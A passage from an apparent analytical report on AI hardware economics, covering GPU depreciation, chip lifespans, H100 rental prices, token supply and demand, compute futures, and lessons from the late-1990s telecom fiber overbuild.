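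If he is right, the $176 billion figure may now be too low. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were expected to spend about $725 billion in 2026, and roughly two-thirds of Microsoft's recent capital spending has gone on short-lived equipment. If the other three have a similar mix and spending stays level through 2028, moving from five- and six-year schedules to three years would add more than $300 billion of depreciation over those three years. Depreciation would be lower in later years as a result, because the total cost of the equipment is the same under any schedule.

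Chris Brightman, of the investment firm Research Affiliates, makes a related argument in Fortune (2026). He treats a machine as used up once its revenue no longer covers the sum of its running costs, the yearly share of its purchase price and the cost of capital, and concludes that AI hardware reaches this point well before five years. This is a good way to judge whether the purchase was wise, but it predicts poorly how long the chip will run, because an owner who has already paid for the chip still gains by renting it out for anything above the running costs.

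The companies mostly argue that chips stay in use for years. Nvidia told analysts in a memo that its customers were still running A100 chips, released in 2020, at high utilization. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and CoreWeave's, Michael Intrator, argued that the contracts customers sign don't fit the idea that chips go obsolete in 18 months, according to Briefly's *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?*. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. But a year earlier, Nadella had told analysts that he was wary of taking several years to write off a single generation of chips, according to INDmoney's *The $176 Billion AI Accounting Trick*. The two remarks are compatible, because a company can expect to use each chip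 for six years and still avoid buying too many at once.

Cooper, who writes about accounting for investors, is not persuaded that the schedules are unreasonable. A useful life is how long a particular company plans to use a machine, so companies with different plans can correctly choose different lives for the same chip. A company that plans to sell early should also subtract the expected sale price before spreading the cost. If a $40,000 machine loses 23% of its value a year, it will sell for about $18,200 after three years. The yearly charge over those three years is about $7,300, compared with $6,700 on a six-year schedule with no sale.

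Burry and the companies also disagree, in effect, about how fast hardware will improve. The table below compares how much of the $40,000 remains on each schedule with the machine's market value at two rates of progress.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts, six-year schedule | $33,300 | $26,700 | $20,000 | $13,300 |
| Market, compute per dollar grows 30% a year | $30,800 | $23,700 | $18,200 | $14,000 |
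| Accounts, three-year schedule | $26,700 | $13,300 | $0 | $0 |
| Market, compute per dollar doubles every year | $20,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 |

A six-year depreciation schedule is about right if each dollar buys about 30% more compute every year, roughly the recent trend. A three-year schedule makes sense only if compute per dollar grows much faster. So a forecaster who agrees with Burry about the chips should also expect compute to get cheaper quickly, which would speed up AI research as long as labs could still pay for it.

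### How long chips last in practice

Chips seldom break. *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* (Sayers, 2026) claims that heat and constant use destroy them in one to three years, but the best data contradict this. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) traces a widely quoted failure rate of 9% a year to Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models. Meta had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, 148 of them from faulty GPUs and 72 from memory faults. But Meta was counting interruptions rather than permanent failures, and most memory errors need only a software repair and a restart.

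Replacement records show much lower rates. At Delta, an American academic computing cluster, staff replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. At 9% a year, 57% of chips would last six years, while at 0.82% about 95% would. The Delta rates rest on six replaced cards, and the H100s had run for only 146 days. However, a much larger sample at Oak Ridge National Laboratory supports them. Only 0.4% of its 27,756 V100 chips had a serious memory error in five and a half years of heavy use.

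Cloud companies have also kept old chips in service for a long time. Zeoli reports that Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after that chip's launch. Microsoft retired the V100 after eight years, and both companies retired the K80 after about seven. These ages overstate how long a typical chip was in use, because they run from each model's launch to the retirement of the last machine, and the companies bought many of the chips years after launch. Still, the ages show that some customers will pay for a chip several generations old.

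Resale prices would settle much of the argument, but few owners sell. Rajgopal notes that the market for used AI chips is thin and that its prices swing with shortages. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) attributes this partly to loan agreements that forbid CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale to sell their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Servers also rarely leave the building where they were installed. The best available test of an old chip's value is therefore the rental price it earns when its first contract ends.

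So far, H100s have held their rental value. According to SemiAnalysis, customers in early 2026 were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. If rents had fallen 23% a year, the renewal rates would have been about half as high. Some of the new contracts run to 2028, when the oldest H100s will be about five years old, so a five-year life already looks realistic for those chips.

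But one shortage may not be typical, and some renewals are poor evidence of a market price. Cape Fear Advisors recommends checking how closely a buyer and seller depend on each other before treating their renewal price as the value of an old chip, and Microsoft supplied 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. CoreWeave's lenders also agreed to a six-year schedule with nothing left at the end, but that may not show confidence in the chips. Lenders to neoclouds usually count on customers' contracts for repayment, and most of those end before the sixth year.

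If power is scarce, an owner may also replace a working chip with a better one. Imagine a site with enough power for either 1,000 old chips or a set of new ones that does three times the work. The work one old chip does rents for $2 an hour. If new chips cost their owner $1.50 an hour for that amount of work, they bring in $6,000 an hour and cost $4,500, leaving $1,500. The old chips are already paid for and bring in $2,000, so the owner keeps them. If the cost of new chips falls to $1.20, they leave $2,400, and the owner should replace the old ones even though they still work. Li's wish to fill Meta's data centers with the latest servers follows this logic. At a site with power to spare, the old chips could be useful for many more years.

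### Why a fast fall in value is ambiguous

The value of old chips can fall quickly for reasons that have opposite effects on AI progress. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute and rents halve. If rents fell because of better chips, the lab gets twice the compute for the same money, and will probably keep getting at least that much. If they fell because chipmakers and cloud companies built too much, the lab also gets twice the compute, but its suppliers lose money and build less in the following years. If they fell because demand for AI fell sharply, the lab's own revenue falls too. If that cut its compute budget to $4 billion, it could afford 20% less compute than before, even at half the price.

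Slow depreciation is just as hard to interpret. Old chips hold their value when hardware stops improving, when supply is limited, or when demand is very strong. In early 2026, AI companies wanted far more compute, and soaring memory prices made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned their plans. A forecaster who saw only that H100s were keeping their value could have concluded that hardware progress had stalled, even though Blackwell chips were much cheaper per unit of compute.

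Other data can help to tell the causes of a fall apart:

| What to check | Better chips | Too much supply | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar of newly released chips | Jumps | Changes little until sellers cut prices | Changes little until sellers cut prices |
| Total hours of compute that customers rent | Rise | Rise | Stall or fall |
| New chips going into service | Near the usual number | Well above the usual number | Falling, as buyers cancel orders |
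| Labs' revenue and use of their models | Keep growing | Keep growing | Stall or fall |

The most useful comparison is between chip rents and the number of hours rented. When rents fall, the cause is supply if customers are renting more hours and demand if they are renting fewer. It is harder to tell whether rents fell because of better chips or an ordinary glut, because a new generation often arrives in large numbers.

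Useful lives are a worse guide than any of these data, because companies revise them rarely and for mixed reasons. Amazon's cut in January 2025, if read as a forecast, implied that AI chips would lose value faster, but about a year later customers were paying the original price for old H100s. The cut may still have been right for Amazon's own machines, which it can retire whenever it wants the space or power.

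Rajgopal used public data to reconstruct Meta's fleet of AI chips, and wants investors to have enough information to judge separately whether chips wear out faster than the accounts assume and whether they earn a good return. If companies disclosed each year how many chips of each generation they have and how many they retired, investors could see which chips they replace early.

Nvidia's Rubin chips should provide a good test of what falling rents mean for AI progress. If H100 rents fall sharply once Rubin arrives in volume, while total hours rented and the labs' revenue keep growing, the likely cause is better and more plentiful chips, and labs will be able to afford more research. If hours and revenue stall too, the fall in rents would be a reason to expect slower progress.

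## What GPU rental prices have signalled

The H100 has already provided one test of what falling rents mean, before Rubin provides another. Its rental price fell for more than two years while AI models improved quickly, then rose by about 40% in half a year. Rental prices are also more current evidence than company accounts, since some rental indexes update every hour.

### The price of an H100 since 2023

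The figures below, in dollars per chip-hour, come from the price history on SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page. The contract column shows the middle half of one-year contract prices, and the composite index is an average across the whole market.

| Period | One-year contract | Midpoint | On demand | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | 3.05 | – | – |
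| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | 2.98 | – | 6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 2.35 | 3.90 | 4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.00 | 2.85–3.15 | 3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 1.95 | 2.50–3.00 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 1.70 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 1.78 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.35 | Sold out | 2.80 |
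| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | 2.40 | Sold out | – |

During the 2023 shortage, renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour. The price then fell gradually to a low of $1.70 in October 2025. By April 2026 it had returned to its level of two years earlier, even though the H100 was by then a four-year-old design.

Rental prices rose because use of AI agents and of image and video generators grew quickly and Anthropic's annualized revenue went from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter. The jump in memory prices also held back new supply. SemiAnalysis reported that by the end of March, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Some renters were subletting parts of their clusters.

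Prices were still fairly high in mid-October. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 an hour for an index of neocloud transactions and a median asking price of $3.53 across 36 listings. The transaction index is above April's one-year price, but the two measure different things, so prices may not have risen.

The market then weakened. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks. On November 30, Parekh reported that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by 29%, from $15.50 to about $11.

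### Why published prices disagree

In late 2023, published hourly rental prices for an H100 included both $6.62 and about $3, and both were accurate. Published prices differ in who the seller is, whether anyone paid them, and how long the customer must commit.

The composite index takes at most one price an hour from each provider and gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. Hyperscalers tend to charge more, which probably explains most of the gap in 2023. To keep out errors, the index rejects implausible jumps, and when a source stops supplying prices, it reuses the last accepted one for a while. As a result, it may react late to a real jump. SemiAnalysis' one-year series is based on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, which the firm checks against actual deals. SemiAnalysis arranges some of those deals and sells the full data, so it has a commercial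 interest in this market.

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the one-year price rose 38% while the composite index fell by four cents. Sellers of on-demand capacity usually set a fixed price and change it only occasionally, so a surge in demand fills their machines long before it raises their prices. When on-demand H100s sold out in February, the composite index rose by one cent. SemiAnalysis therefore recommends watching how full the machines are rather than the on-demand price.

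Asking prices can also be well above what customers pay, as October's gap of 79 cents between listings and transactions suggests. Large customers negotiate privately, and public databases seldom include their prices.

Contract length matters even more. Cape Fear Advisors collected figures, mostly from company disclosures, on what several suppliers earn per megawatt. SemiAnalysis equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a recent Blackwell model, so these figures can be roughly converted to earnings per chip-hour.

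| Deal | Buyer's commitment | Per megawatt per year | Rough price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's short contracts | 3 to 6 months | About $40 million | $9.50 |
| SpaceX with Anthropic and Google (HSBC's estimate) | 90 days' notice after an initial period | $22 million to $50 million | $5.20 to $11.90 |
| IREN's recent contracts | 3 years | Over $20 million | Over $4.75 |
| Nvidia with IREN | 5 years | $18.2 million to $18.7 million | $4.30 to $4.45 |
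| Nscale's average | 5 years | $13.45 million | $3.20 |
| Microsoft with IREN | 5 years | $9.7 million | $2.30 |

The short contracts cost about four times as much as the cheapest five-year one. Part of the difference is a discount for commitment, since a supplier can borrow against a five-year contract. Part of it may reflect an expectation that rents would fall. If rents started at $40 million and fell by the same percentage every year, a three-year average of $20 million would imply a fall of about 40% a year, and the five-year averages would imply falls of 30% to 55%. At recent rates of progress, better hardware alone would explain a fall of about 23% a year. On this reading, suppliers and customers did not expect the shortage prices of 2026 to last.

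That reading is only approximate, because the contracts date from different months, the megawatts may not cover the same equipment, and some customers are much safer to lend to than others. Long-term contracts can also cost more than renting on demand, as some did in price projections from the data company Silicon Data that SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April 2026. Some companies were so anxious to secure machines that they paid extra to lock them in.

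### How rents can fall while demand grows

A falling price shows that supply is growing faster than demand at the old price. Demand may still be growing very quickly.

In 2025, the world's stock of AI compute tripled, while the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract fell about 14%. If all that compute had rented at the H100's price per unit, the total rental bill would have risen about 2.6-fold (3 × 0.86). The real increase was probably smaller, since newer chips rent for less per unit of work, but no plausible correction would make it a decrease.

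Newer chips also push down rental prices for older ones, even when demand is strong. From early 2023 to October 2025, the price of a one-year rental fell by about 21% a year. Ordinary hardware progress would be expected to lower it by about 23% a year, which is enough to explain the decline.

The two kinds of chip aren't perfect substitutes, which slows the fall. SemiAnalysis' April index put the B200, a Blackwell chip, at $3.68 an hour, and its H100 index was at $2.82. If a B200 does twice as much work per hour as an H100, the same work costs about a third less on the B200. The newest systems are best for serving very large models, but some training work still costs less on H100s.

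Finally, the open market is a small part of GPU rental. AI labs mostly sign four- or five-year contracts for clusters of 50 megawatts or more. One-year contracts serve smaller companies and labs that have run short of compute, and on-demand rental is often leftover capacity. Small changes in what the labs do can therefore move open-market prices a lot.

In a simplified market of 100 chips, one lab has 80 on a long contract. The other 20 rent by the month, and the lab rents 10 of those while it waits for 30 new chips. When the new chips arrive, it returns the 10. The lab's growth from 90 chips to 110 then lowers the monthly price, because the owners of the 10 idle chips cut prices to find new renters.

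The same effect worked in the other direction in early 2026. Labs renewed their expiring H100 contracts, so those chips never came back to the open market. Most large new clusters were also for labs, which left little new capacity for anyone else.

### Prices against capability

The fall convinced many people that the AI boom was weakening. Carmen Li, the head of Silicon Data, recalled in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that people told her in 2025 that nobody needed a price index because compute would only get cheaper. Another SemiAnalysis essay describes skeptics who were sure AI could never justify the trillions of dollars of planned spending. Li and SemiAnalysis gave these accounts after prices had turned, and both sell price data, so they may overstate how common the pessimism was. But Michael Burry did start his campaign over depreciation in November 2025, a month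 after the low.

The fall in rents was a badly misleading guide to AI progress. Over those 30 months, the time horizon of AI agents grew about 20-fold if it doubled every seven months. Rents were lowest in October 2025, the same month from which METR dates the faster progress of Anthropic's models.

The 2026 rise in rental prices followed faster AI progress. SemiAnalysis dates the point when AI agents began to work really well to December 2025, and the one-year price had barely moved by then. Most of the rise came in February and March, three to five months after METR's starting point, when anyone could already use the new models. Forecasters could therefore have learned little about capability from the rise that the models did not already show. It was more useful as evidence that customers were now paying enough for agents to strain the world's supply of chips.

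The unexpected part of the rise is a better measure than the total rise. At the usual rate of decline, a $1.70 contract should have cost about $1.53 by March 2026, but it cost $2.35, or 54% more. By the same standard, the fall before October 2025 was almost entirely expected. The 54% reflects memory prices as well as demand. A forecaster interested in AI progress would want to remove the effect of memory prices, but the public series give no way to do so.

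SemiAnalysis noted that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI chips, were near the bottom of their recent range while rents were rising sharply, because investors still expected a glut. It concluded that rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall. That was apparently right for about half a year, but since November the investors' view has looked more accurate.

### Whether demand for tokens is outgrowing supply

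In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the number people wanted. To estimate supply, it assumed that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, were running one model, Kimi K2.6. This was the best downloadable model at the time and about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025.

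To answer a prompt, a chip first reads all of it, which mostly requires arithmetic, and then writes the answer one token at a time, which mostly requires moving data in and out of memory. Epoch AI calculated how long each step takes, allowed for overlap between them, and corrected the result using 111 real tests. The correction cut the estimated output of one GB200 system from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

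Epoch AI's demand estimates are much rougher. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and an outside estimate for all providers was about 5 billion. Both had grown roughly tenfold in a year, while token production capacity was growing about 3.4-fold. Those totals include the prompts that models read, so Epoch AI separately estimated the tokens that models write. Meta's employees averaged about 1 million a day, and Apple reportedly let some engineers spend enough to generate 25 million a day with Kimi K2.6. If every software engineer who uses AI daily generated output tokens at those rates, the total would be between 200 million and 4 billion a second.

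If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to capacity grows about 2.9-fold a year. The last two columns apply that rate to the low and high ends of Epoch AI's demand range.

| Tokens read and written per request | Capacity, output tokens per second | Time until shortage, high demand | Time until shortage, low demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 (ordinary use) | 20 billion | 18 months | Over 4 years |
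| 25,000 and 1,000 (typical coding agent) | 6 billion | 4 to 5 months | Over 3 years |
| 128,000 and 1,000 (long coding session) | 500 million | Already short | 10 months |

Epoch AI concluded that a shortage was probably near, especially for agents that work through long documents or large programs. The table supports the claim about agents, but its dates for a shortage range from the past to 2030. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind these token counts are, and a tenfold rise in tokens from small models needs far less than ten times the compute. Falling prices also explain some of the growth in use. But the estimate doesn't account for the chips that labs keep for research, so customers will feel a shortage sooner than it implies.

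AI companies also rationed their products that spring, which is evidence of a compute shortage independent of the rental indexes. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers use up their limits faster at busy times and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while four million developers a week were using its coding assistant.

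By November the forecast looked less certain. Capacity for agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, faster than in Epoch AI's May calculation. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth of 47% equals about 4.7-fold a year. If Anthropic is typical, demand from paying customers is growing about as fast as the capacity to serve them, and a few large deliveries could tip the market into surplus.

Policy may have added to the surplus. Parekh points out that new US limits on Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers may free some of those machines for American labs, just as a lot of other capacity comes up for rent. In that case, rents would fall while OpenAI and Anthropic gained compute and their Chinese rivals lost it. Weaker demand could also lower rents. Data on how many hours customers rent would help tell the two explanations apart, but the public indexes give only prices.

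A surplus would help the labs in 2027 by making compute cheaper, but it could hurt progress later if suppliers cut their orders for new machines, as telecom companies did after 2000 while internet traffic kept growing. Those cuts would reduce the number of machines arriving from 2028.

### Compute futures

Futures contracts on GPU rents might show where traders expect rents to go. CME Group, which runs several of the largest American futures exchanges, announced on August 11, 2026 that it would list two on October 5, one for the H100 and one for the B200. According to 金融界's *两款算力期货，10月5日挂牌* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, each contract covers one month's rent of one chip. At October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour, that is about $2,000. The contracts are based on indexes that Silicon Data calculates every day from prices at hyperscalers, other cloud companies, and data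 centers that house customers' machines, and from private rental deals.

Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, said the futures contracts would give AI compute its first public reference price, although SemiAnalysis had already made its one-year H100 index free to read. The launch was delayed, and Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME would not have approval by early October from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. The CFTC extended its review to November 9, citing "novel or complex issues," according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). It was also consulting the public on compute contracts in general. *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) counted more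 than 100 responses.

*CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reported in August that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected to the long review because Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events, already offered something similar. On November 18, other exchanges, including Nodal and Architect, were still seeking approval for compute futures (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*). So no heavily traded price curve exists yet. Silicon Data publishes projections of on-demand prices for the A100, H100 and B200, which it describes as the industry's "collective expectation," but no exchange backs them.

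The contracts are more like electricity futures than oil futures, the comparison a CME executive made, because unused chip time can't be stored. If oil for delivery next year is much more expensive than oil today, traders can buy it now, store it and sell it later, which keeps the two prices close together. Without storage, the price of compute for next December would depend much more on what traders expect for that month, so that price would be more useful to forecasters.

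Listing futures on both an old chip and a newer one would also help show why traders expect rents to fall. If futures a year ahead traded 40% below today's rent for the H100 but only 10% below for the B200, traders would be expecting better chips to make the H100 obsolete. If both traded 40% below, they would more likely be expecting a glut or weak demand. The comparison would become less informative as the B200 aged, and a Rubin contract would work better in its place.

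The futures curve would also be biased. Data center owners and their lenders lose money when GPU rents fall, so they would sell futures to protect themselves, while labs that expect to rent chips would buy them. If owners and lenders were more eager to sell than labs were to buy, the futures price would settle below what traders expected rents to be, and a forecaster would mistake this hedging for pessimism. The bias could change with the balance between the two groups. Few traders may want to deal several years ahead, and a thinly traded market gives a poor forecast.

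Even a perfect price curve would predict only the rent of a standard chip. Large labs negotiate privately, and the prices they pay can move differently from any index. Predicted rents also would not show how much better models will become, for the same reasons that today's rents are hard to interpret.

Futures on the price of AI tokens might reveal more about AI progress than futures on chip prices alone. The Hyperliquid Policy Center, which lobbies for a crypto trading platform and has an interest in new markets, asked the CFTC in October to allow both. Suppose traders expected chip rents to stay level for a year while the price of a token from some fixed model halved. Unless they also expected sellers' profits to shrink, they would be predicting that each chip will produce about twice as many tokens. The two prices together would give a market forecast of efficiency gains in running models,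 which outsiders now have to estimate after the fact, but they would not capture improvements in what the models can do.

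## How similar signals misled in the telecom overbuild

In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than their customers needed. Investors had relied on growth statistics, order books, long contracts and loans from suppliers, much as AI forecasters do now. The crash that began in 2000 ruined many of those companies, but internet use kept growing. Because the outcome is known, the episode can show which signals would have helped forecast internet use.

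*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003), a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond article, dates the boom from 1997 and attributes it to changes in technology and regulation. These changes made market forecasts highly uncertain, and the forecasts proved highly inaccurate.

### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

The most influential of those forecasts was that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. Some people said it doubled every three months (16-fold a year) or every four (eightfold). The industry associated the claim with Mike O'Dell and John Sidgmore, executives at WorldCom's internet business, UUNet. But Odlyzko (2010) explained on a mailing list for network engineers that the two men had mostly been talking about capacity rather than traffic, and only about UUNet's own network.

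Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), both at AT&T's research laboratories, estimated in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* that traffic was growing by about 100% a year. They published the paper in October 1998, more than a year before the crash. A US Department of Commerce report had put growth at about 1,000% a year, a figure that Coffman and Odlyzko (1999) traced to a report whose data ended in 1996.

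The middle column below gives estimates from Odlyzko (2002), in *Bytes and bits*. The last column shows what the 1996 figure would have become if it had doubled every hundred days.

| December | Traffic on US internet backbones (terabytes a month) | If traffic had doubled every 100 days since 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16.3 | – |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
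| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 470 million |

The claim that internet traffic doubled every hundred days had once been nearly true. Between 1994 and 1996 traffic grew 92-fold, doubling every 112 days. Growth then slowed to roughly twofold a year, but people kept quoting the old rate. By the end of 2001, the hundred-day rule would have overstated traffic by a factor of about 7,000 to 12,000.

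Anyone could have rejected the claim without inside data. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko calculated that doubling every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000 would have multiplied traffic 17 million times. At that level, each of 500 million users would have been drawing 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most users at the time had modems limited to 28,000 bits a second and were typically online for less than an hour a day.

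According to *The Growth Rate* (2017), the slowdown that began in 1997, back to a "mere doubling every year", was also an early warning that the bubble would burst. Measuring use could have given investors three years' notice, while prices and order books were still rising.

### How the claim reached investment plans

James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3 Communications, told financial analysts while discussing its third-quarter 2000 results that traffic was doubling every three or four months. He cited this as proof that the supply of fiber in the United States could not meet demand within the next few years. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), repeated the claim in a book the same year, giving the doubling time as 90 days. Odlyzko thought the claim had surely helped to inflate the shares of optical equipment makers. If demand was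 outrunning capacity, whoever built next could expect to make almost unlimited money.

Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, did not rely on the exaggerated estimates of demand growth. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a discussion among network engineers, Odlyzko wrote that the company's business plan assumed demand would double about once a year, as it did. The plan also assumed that competitors would struggle to get undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and permits. Competitors got them easily enough, and many were building because they believed the exaggerated estimates. Global Crossing failed largely because it underestimated how much capacity they would add.

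While Global Crossing was planning for 100% growth a year, the rest of the industry, the press and the FCC were talking about 1,000%. Odlyzko found only one commentator, George Gilder, who had pointed out the difference in print, and Gilder drew the wrong conclusion from it. The builder's planning assumption was much better evidence than the industry's public statements. Forecasters can compare Anthropic's public statements with its orders in the same way, but Anthropic orders cautiously because it fears bankruptcy, so its orders don't reflect its best guess.

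Capacity grew faster than traffic even where nobody was speculating. On the link between the Swiss academic network and the United States, traffic grew by 88% a year from May 1996 to February 2001, while capacity grew by 165%. At those rates, the link ended the period about a fifth as full as it began. Odlyzko considered this normal, because users want fast responses and buy spare capacity as prices fall. An underused network is therefore weak evidence of a glut. Extra capacity also created little extra traffic. When the operators tripled the capacity of a badly congested link in December 1998, traffic growth picked up only briefly. Odlyzko later listed "build it and they will come" among the most destructive myths of the boom.

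The length of telecom contracts was also misleading. Companies sold undersea capacity for 25 years at a time, as they always had. But a buyer whose traffic doubles every year needs eight times as much capacity after three years, and by then the original link is hardly worth keeping. Odlyzko concluded that a 25-year contract was useful for about three years. Anthropic's five-year chip leases are more exposed to this problem than its minimum commitments to Amazon and Google, which are for sums of money rather than particular machines.

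### Sales that were really swaps

Telecom companies often sold one another capacity through an indefeasible right of use, a contract that gives the buyer exclusive use of a set amount of capacity for a number of years. This made sense when one company was short of capacity on a route and another had spare capacity. In 2000 and 2001, companies with too much capacity began selling it to each other.

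Suppose two companies with idle cables each sell the other $100 million of capacity for 20 years. The payments cancel out. But if both can count the sale immediately, each reports $100 million of revenue this year and only $5 million a year of expense for the capacity it bought. The industry's revenue rises by $200 million, although customers are sending no more data than before.

The accounting rules did not allow this in most cases. Morrissey (2002), then deputy chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission, explained the rules to Congress in *Testimony Concerning Telecommunications Accounting Issues*. A seller could count all the revenue at once only if the contract was a lease of specific, identifiable assets and met further tests. In a swap, the capacity a company received also had to differ in kind from what it gave up. He added that if the two companies paid each other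 equal amounts of cash, this would raise serious questions about whether the deal had any real purpose.

In *Capacity Swaps by Global Crossing and Qwest* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2002), committee investigators found that Global Crossing had reported $720 million of cash revenue from swaps in the first half of 2001. One of its sales executives wrote in June 2000 that she worried about "buying something we don't really need to trade for the revenue." An internal review found that the company could not afford to connect about $1 billion of the capacity it had bought. Qwest, another carrier, sold over $1 billion of capacity in 2001, more than two-thirds of it through swaps. Some employees made side agreements that would have changed the accounting, and hid them from the accountants. In September 2002 Qwest announced that it would restate about $950 million of swap revenue.

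Loan terms added to the pressure. In May 2001 Global Crossing's finance chief warned in an email that the company risked breaking bank agreements that affected about $6 billion of financing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Swaps Misled, Data Show*. He wrote that large swaps would have "a big effect" on keeping the loans in good standing.

Capacity swaps were most valuable to companies like Global Crossing and Qwest when real demand fell short, so reported capacity sales became less reliable just as the market turned. AI backlogs also count some dollars more than once, but a lab eventually uses the machines, while much of the capacity that Global Crossing and Qwest traded was not needed.

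### Suppliers that lent to their customers

Lucent and Nortel, two of the largest makers of telecom equipment, lent money to their customers. Estimates of the amounts vary. IT World Canada's *Telecom equipment giants rethink the value of vendor financing model* gives company figures for 2000 of $7.5 billion at Lucent and $5.2 billion at Nortel, and a research firm's estimates of $8.1 billion and $4.1 billion. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* puts Lucent's commitments at $5.7 billion.

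| Supplier | Customer | Credit offered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | ICG Communications | $180 million | Bankrupt |
| Cisco | Rhythms NetConnections | $75 million | Close to failure |
| Nortel | NETtel Communications | $150 million | Bankrupt; the highest bid for its assets was $21.4 million |
| Lucent | TeleCorp PCS | $425 million | Lucent gave it more time |

Lucent set aside $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans in its 2001 and 2002 financial years, mostly because of lending in earlier years. That is 43% to 61% of its lending in 2000, depending on the estimate.

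Supplier loans made orders a poor measure of demand, because an order depended on the supplier's willingness to lend as well as on the customer's need. Orders fell when lending shrank. Lucent's customer financing fell to $2.4 billion in 2001, and its backlog fell from $8.7 billion in September 2000 to $4.3 billion a year later. Customers could cancel some of the orders in the backlog without penalty.

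Nearly all of Lucent's remaining backlog was due for delivery within a year, so it shrank quickly when new orders fell. A backlog of longer contracts would shrink more slowly. If a cloud company that signs the same value of five-year contracts every year signed nothing for a year, its backlog would fall by only 36%, whereas a backlog of one-year contracts would disappear. Forecasters wanting an early warning should therefore watch the value of new contracts signed each quarter, which they can estimate by adding the revenue a company earned from its backlog that quarter to the change in the backlog.

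### Orders that customers placed twice

Customers also inflated order books during shortages by ordering the same equipment from more than one seller. If 100 customers each need one router and order it from two distributors, the manufacturer sees 200 orders. Each customer cancels the remaining order when one router arrives. If the manufacturer doesn't know about the duplicates, it assumes the 100 cancellations came from customers who got tired of waiting. It then overestimates both demand and how much customers dislike delay, and eventually builds too much capacity.

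Erica Plambeck, who studied this problem at Stanford after reading about Cisco's losses, told MHL News that Intel and other chipmakers considered bookings data irrelevant because they could not separate duplicate orders from true demand. Yet these companies see far more of their own orders than any outsider does.

AI labs have less reason to order twice, at least under contracts with minimum commitments, because they would have to pay both suppliers. Duplicates are more likely in contracts that are easy to leave or that depend on a supplier raising money. A lab that doubts whether a new neocloud will finish its building could reasonably sign with two and expect to need only one. Part of the $213.8 billion that Anthropic put in these kinds of contracts may be insurance against such failures, although its published figures don't show this.

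### How Cisco's purchase commitments became losses

Cisco, the largest maker of the routers that direct internet traffic, was also a buyer. It had struggled to get enough components during the boom, so it stocked up on parts with long lead times and made binding commitments to buy more. Demand then fell suddenly. In its annual report for the year to July 2001, Cisco (2001) recorded a charge of $2.25 billion for inventory and commitments it did not expect to need.

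By the end of that July, Cisco had used $572 million of the money it had set aside:

- $329 million went to settling purchase commitments. The settlements cost less than Cisco had expected, so it got $129 million of this back.
- $105 million covered parts that it scrapped.
- $89 million covered parts that it sold, and $49 million covered parts that it used after all.

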